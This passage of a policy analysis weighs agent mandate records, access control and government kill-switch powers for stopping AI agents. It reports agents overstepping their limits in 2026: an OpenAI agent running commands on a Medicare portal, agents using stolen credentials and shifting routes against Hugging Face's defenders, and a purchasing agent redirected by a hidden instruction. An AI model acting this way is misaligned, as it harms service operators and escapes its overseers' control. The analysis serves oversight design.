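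Mandate records might have helped providers apply a list of permitted customers where one customer acts for many others. If a bookkeeping firm runs agents for 40 workshops and only two of the workshops are on the list, the provider sees a single account. If each request carried a record of which workshop it was for, the provider could serve those two and refuse the other 38.

### The Medicare portal

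Two accounts of the Medicare breach seem to conflict. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's own code sent visitors to a guest address that required no password, which led some security researchers to doubt that the agent had hacked anything. But OpenAI told Services Australia, in an email quoted by Information Age, that its model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The model read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

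Both accounts can be true. The agent needed no password to reach the portal, but it then did more than request statistics. OpenAI's email is the better evidence of what the agent did there, because the company had records of the run and little reason to exaggerate.

The portal admitted anonymous visitors, so it could not have refused an agent for lacking a mandate. If it had demanded records, OpenAI's agent would probably have presented one that permitted it to read public health statistics, and the portal would have let it in. The later instructions fell outside any such permission, but the flaw was in the software that should have rejected them. Repairing the flaw would have stopped people as well as agents.

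OpenAI could have enforced a mandate on its own side, with a program that checks every request before it leaves the company's network. That program would have needed rules about how agents may use a website, as well as which websites they may contact. Martin describes an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, of agents it linked to OpenAI. While looking up ordinary data, these agents tried attacks such as command injection, which hides a command in what looks like a normal request. A rule that merely permits agents to read a website would let many such requests through.

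McMullen uses this case to argue that governments need records of their own rather than a vendor's account. A mandate held by OpenAI would not meet that need, though it would show investigators what the company had asked the agent to do. Services Australia needed complete server logs to learn what the agent did.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face had access controls, but the agents got past some of them with stolen credentials. According to FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece that summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents kept finding new routes as defenders closed the old ones. Many of their actions failed, but they tried so many that they eventually found a sequence that worked.

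Mandate records tied to a private key would have made the theft less useful if Hugging Face's internal services had required them with every request. But this protection comes from the key, and a company can require a key without recording an agent's purpose or spending limits.

Records probably wouldn't have sped up attribution. When a service refuses an intruder because it has no record, the service's operators still don't know who sent the intruder. The agents had also taken control of OpenAI's internal software store, so they might have attacked a program that checked mandates if they could reach it.

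### The agent that orders solvent

The furniture maker's record permits only screws, glue and fabric, so the supplier's software refuses the solvent even though €4,000 is within the limit for one order. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, proposes that the checking software also issue a signed "denial receipt" recording which agent tried to do what and why the software refused. If the supplier passes the receipt to the authority, the authority learns of the attempt, the agent and the limits of its permission from a single document.

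It can then ask the furniture maker to revoke that agent's record. This stops only that agent's purchases. The supplier can verify the revocation at the record's status address, and the furniture maker can lift the restriction by issuing a new record once it has dealt with the hidden instruction. Without records, the simplest way to stop the agent would be to suspend the furniture maker's account with the AI provider, which would also stop two other purchasing agents, the customer-service chatbot and the designers' tool. Purity would be 20%, because only one of the five systems was the target.

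Erik P would also tie each permission to a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings. If anyone swapped the model after approval, the permission would stop working. This protects against tampering, but a routine update would also invalidate the permission, so the furniture maker would have to renew its records whenever it changed the software.

All of this depends on the supplier checking the mandate record. The solvent supplier has a financial reason to check, but the operator of a free statistics website does not.

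### The criminal's agent

The criminal can sign a valid mandate for his agent. He is its principal, he wants it to buy laptops, and it stays within its instructions. A mandate record shows that the principal agreed to an action, but it doesn't show that the action is lawful or that the card belongs to him.

A mandate record is useful against a criminal only if somebody has verified who signed it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design in which an agent registers through a third party that links it to a legally responsible person, and a shop can ask this registry to trace the agent if something goes wrong. A criminal could still register under a stolen name or pay someone to lend him theirs, as criminals do with bank accounts. That would cost him money and give investigators another lead, but the registry would not stop him before his first purchase.

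### Refusing every agent without a record

A shop could go further and refuse every agent that doesn't carry a record from a verified principal. The precision of this rule depends on who has adopted records. Suppose 100,000 legitimate agents and 1,000 harmful ones visit a group of shops in a day, and 90% of the legitimate agents and 5% of the harmful ones carry a record.

- The shops refuse 950 harmful agents and admit 50.
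- They also refuse 10,000 legitimate agents and admit 90,000.
- Coverage is 95%, but purity is only 8.7% (950 of 10,950).

The shops turn away more than ten honest customers' agents for every harmful one, but the share of harmful agents among those they admit falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,800. Whether the added safety is worth the lost sales depends on how much damage one harmful agent can do.

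The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Harmful agents refused | Legitimate agents refused | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 of 1,000 | 10,000 of 100,000 | 8.7% | 95% |
| 99% of legitimate agents carry records | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 48.7% | 95% |
| Half of the harmful agents obtain records | 500 of 1,000 | 10,000 of 100,000 | 4.8% | 50% |
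| Only 1,000 legitimate agents visit, as during an attack on a small shop | 950 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90.5% | 95% |
| Shops ask for records only when an agent orders restricted goods | 760 of 1,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 60.3% | 76% |
| Harmful agents carry records as often as legitimate ones | 100 of 1,000 | 10,000 of 100,000 | 1.0% | 10% |

Even at 99% adoption, if the shops refused agents without records, they would turn away slightly more legitimate agents than harmful ones, because legitimate agents are so much more common. During an attack, harmful agents make up a larger share of those arriving, and the same rule becomes precise. A shop could therefore admit agents without records on normal days and refuse them only during an attack.

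The row on restricted goods assumes that 5,000 honest agents and 800 harmful ones order such goods. Asking only these agents for records, rather than every agent, reduces the number of honest agents refused from 10,000 to 500, while 240 harmful agents get through. Hadfield and colleagues favour this kind of graduated check, with stricter requirements for activities such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material. This approach seems the best way to introduce records while many honest users still lack them.

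The last row comes closest to the real incidents of 2026. OpenAI, a known company, would presumably have given its research agents valid records, so agents without records would have been no more likely to fail than agents with them. Refusing agents without records would then be no better than refusing 10% of all agents at random. The rule defends against people who avoid identification, but to catch honest companies' mistakes, a service has to compare each action with the terms of the record.

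### Access control or shutdown powers

Some security specialists think the debate about shutting down AI systems should start with what agents can access. Garrett Gross, writing in SC Media, argues that an agent has already acted by the time anyone uses a kill switch. In his view, every major incident was a failure of access control, because an agent had more access than anyone intended. He would give each agent its own identity, check every request, and cut off access automatically when an agent misbehaves. Gross works for Portnox, which sells access-control software, but he still calls a federal shutdown power a reasonable insurance policy.

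The 2026 cases support much of this argument. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were over before OpenAI connected them with its agents, so an official with the power to shut down an AI system would have had nothing left to stop. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately to deal with such intrusions. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety.

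But access control did not prevent either incident. The Medicare portal deliberately admitted everyone, and Hugging Face's defences stopped the intrusion only after the agents had stolen credentials. If one service blocks an agent but it is still attacking others, somebody has to stop it at its source, and the company running it may refuse or be slow to notice. Thierer's worry about minimum standards applies to almost any safety law, so it is a reason to set the standard well rather than to have none.

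The two kinds of control also overlap in practice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" that Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells. It lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but such a product presumably can't block a password that the agent has stolen elsewhere.

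H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require narrow controls as well as broad ones. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered company would have to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law, even where no catastrophe threatens. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on a system to a backup or an earlier version. Such transfers would reduce the harm to bystanders when a shutdown can't be precise. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year.

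It is probably best to keep both, with services routinely checking agents' permissions and officials able to shut down the rare agent that gets past those checks and is still running. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

Neither approach does much about the criminal's own server. Axios mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Shutting off such chips could stop a downloaded model, but it would also stop everything else running on them, and the criminal could look for older chips that need no licence.

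### Who would receive, read and carry out an order

Someone has to be available to give a precise order. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for a day and a half, although Services Australia had a security centre that operated around the clock. Even after staff had read it, officials on 17 September scheduled a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. An agent that was still active could have done a lot of damage in that time, so both governments and AI companies need an emergency contact who can act at night.

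Such a desk would need only ten people. Keeping two on duty at all times takes 336 working hours a week, and each person works about 35 hours after allowing for leave and training. Rosen and Covino propose a more ambitious arrangement for the United States, with a reserve of security-cleared experts and a council that could call on them when an AI incident crossed a set severity threshold. This arrangement would suit an event like the Fable 5 dispute. A single agent buying solvent would presumably never cross the threshold, so routine cases would still need the desk.

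Governments also lack people who can judge what a record means. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US government's main AI testing body, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Rosen and Covino want it to receive at least $84 million a year. In November, Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, named shortages of technical staff among the obstacles to using agents in government, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said in FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that the department no longer had the resources for people to supervise AI tasks.

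Machine-readable records reduce this problem because software can compare an order with a spending limit, but a person still has to decide whether "workshop supplies" includes solvent. For federal purchases, the FedScoop opinion piece proposes an "authority statement" that lists an agent's credentials, the networks it can reach and the actions it can take without approval. Comparing this statement with the mandate record would show, before anything went wrong, whether the agent could do much more than it was supposed to do.

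The order must name something its recipient can look up. A supplier can carry out the instruction "refuse record 2026-0914, and all records derived from it, until Friday at 18:00" within minutes, but it would have to investigate before it could carry out "refuse agents controlled by this fraud ring". Payment companies, cloud companies and registries would need the same kind of instruction, signed to prove it comes from the authority, because a forged order could stop an honest company from operating for a day.

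Privacy protection adds a step. If agents use a different identifier with each business, as in Hadfield and colleagues' design, an authority that gets an agent's identifier from one supplier needs the registry to translate it before sending an order to another. The registry might require a legal process first, so a government that wanted to act within an hour would also need a judge on call. Agents can also be copied, and Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to show which agents descend from which. Without that information, an authority might stop one agent and leave its copies running.

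### Orders across borders

Mandate records could solve part of the cross-border problem by technical means. If a Spanish authority orders a Spanish furniture maker to revoke its agent's record, a German supplier's software will reject the agent at the next status check, so no one has to order the supplier to act.

This fails when the principal is in a country that won't cooperate. The German authority would then have to order German services to refuse the record, and the agent could keep buying from services in other countries. If the agent buys equally from ten suppliers in five countries, and two of them are German, the order stops a fifth of its purchases.

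Governments could agree to honour each other's orders, but they would need rules to stop a government from making suppliers around the world refuse the agents of a foreign competitor or an exiled journalist. Suppliers would need to know which foreign authorities they must obey and on what grounds they may object. Obtaining information is easier than stopping an agent. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors and courts in one member state demand data directly from many online service providers in another, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. The rules could help identify who rented a server, but they apply only in criminal cases and don't let anyone order the server switched off.

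Wider agreement looks distant. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders, including Australia's Albanese, signed a call in September for common standards and shared incident reports, but the United States and China did not. Singapore has proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards. Nobody has settled whether one country would accept another's evaluation of an AI system under such a treaty, or whether any international body could enforce it. Technical standards can't settle these questions, because a standard for revoking a record doesn't oblige anyone to check whether the record has been revoked.

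### What has been measured

None of these proposals includes a measurement of how precisely an authority could use an agent's mandate record to stop it. Hadfield and colleagues present a design from a two-day workshop with 25 participants. Erik P lists tests, such as replaying an old request or using a stolen token, and the refusal each should produce, but gives no results and asks the US standards institute to set up pilots. Lan and colleagues' simulations at eBay measured how fast software can check payment mandates, and Aviv and colleagues attacked a payment system they had built themselves. Neither experiment involved a government order. Companies or agencies may have run relevant exercises without publishing them.

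A supplier, a payment company and a regulator could test fairly cheaply whether mandate records make interventions more precise. They could run 1,000 test agents, 20 of which secretly break their purchasing limits. The regulator would try to stop those 20, first with only logins and server logs and then with mandate records as well. Observers would measure purity, coverage and the time from the first bad order to the last. They could then repeat the test with records for only half of the agents, with the status server offline, and with the payment company in another country.
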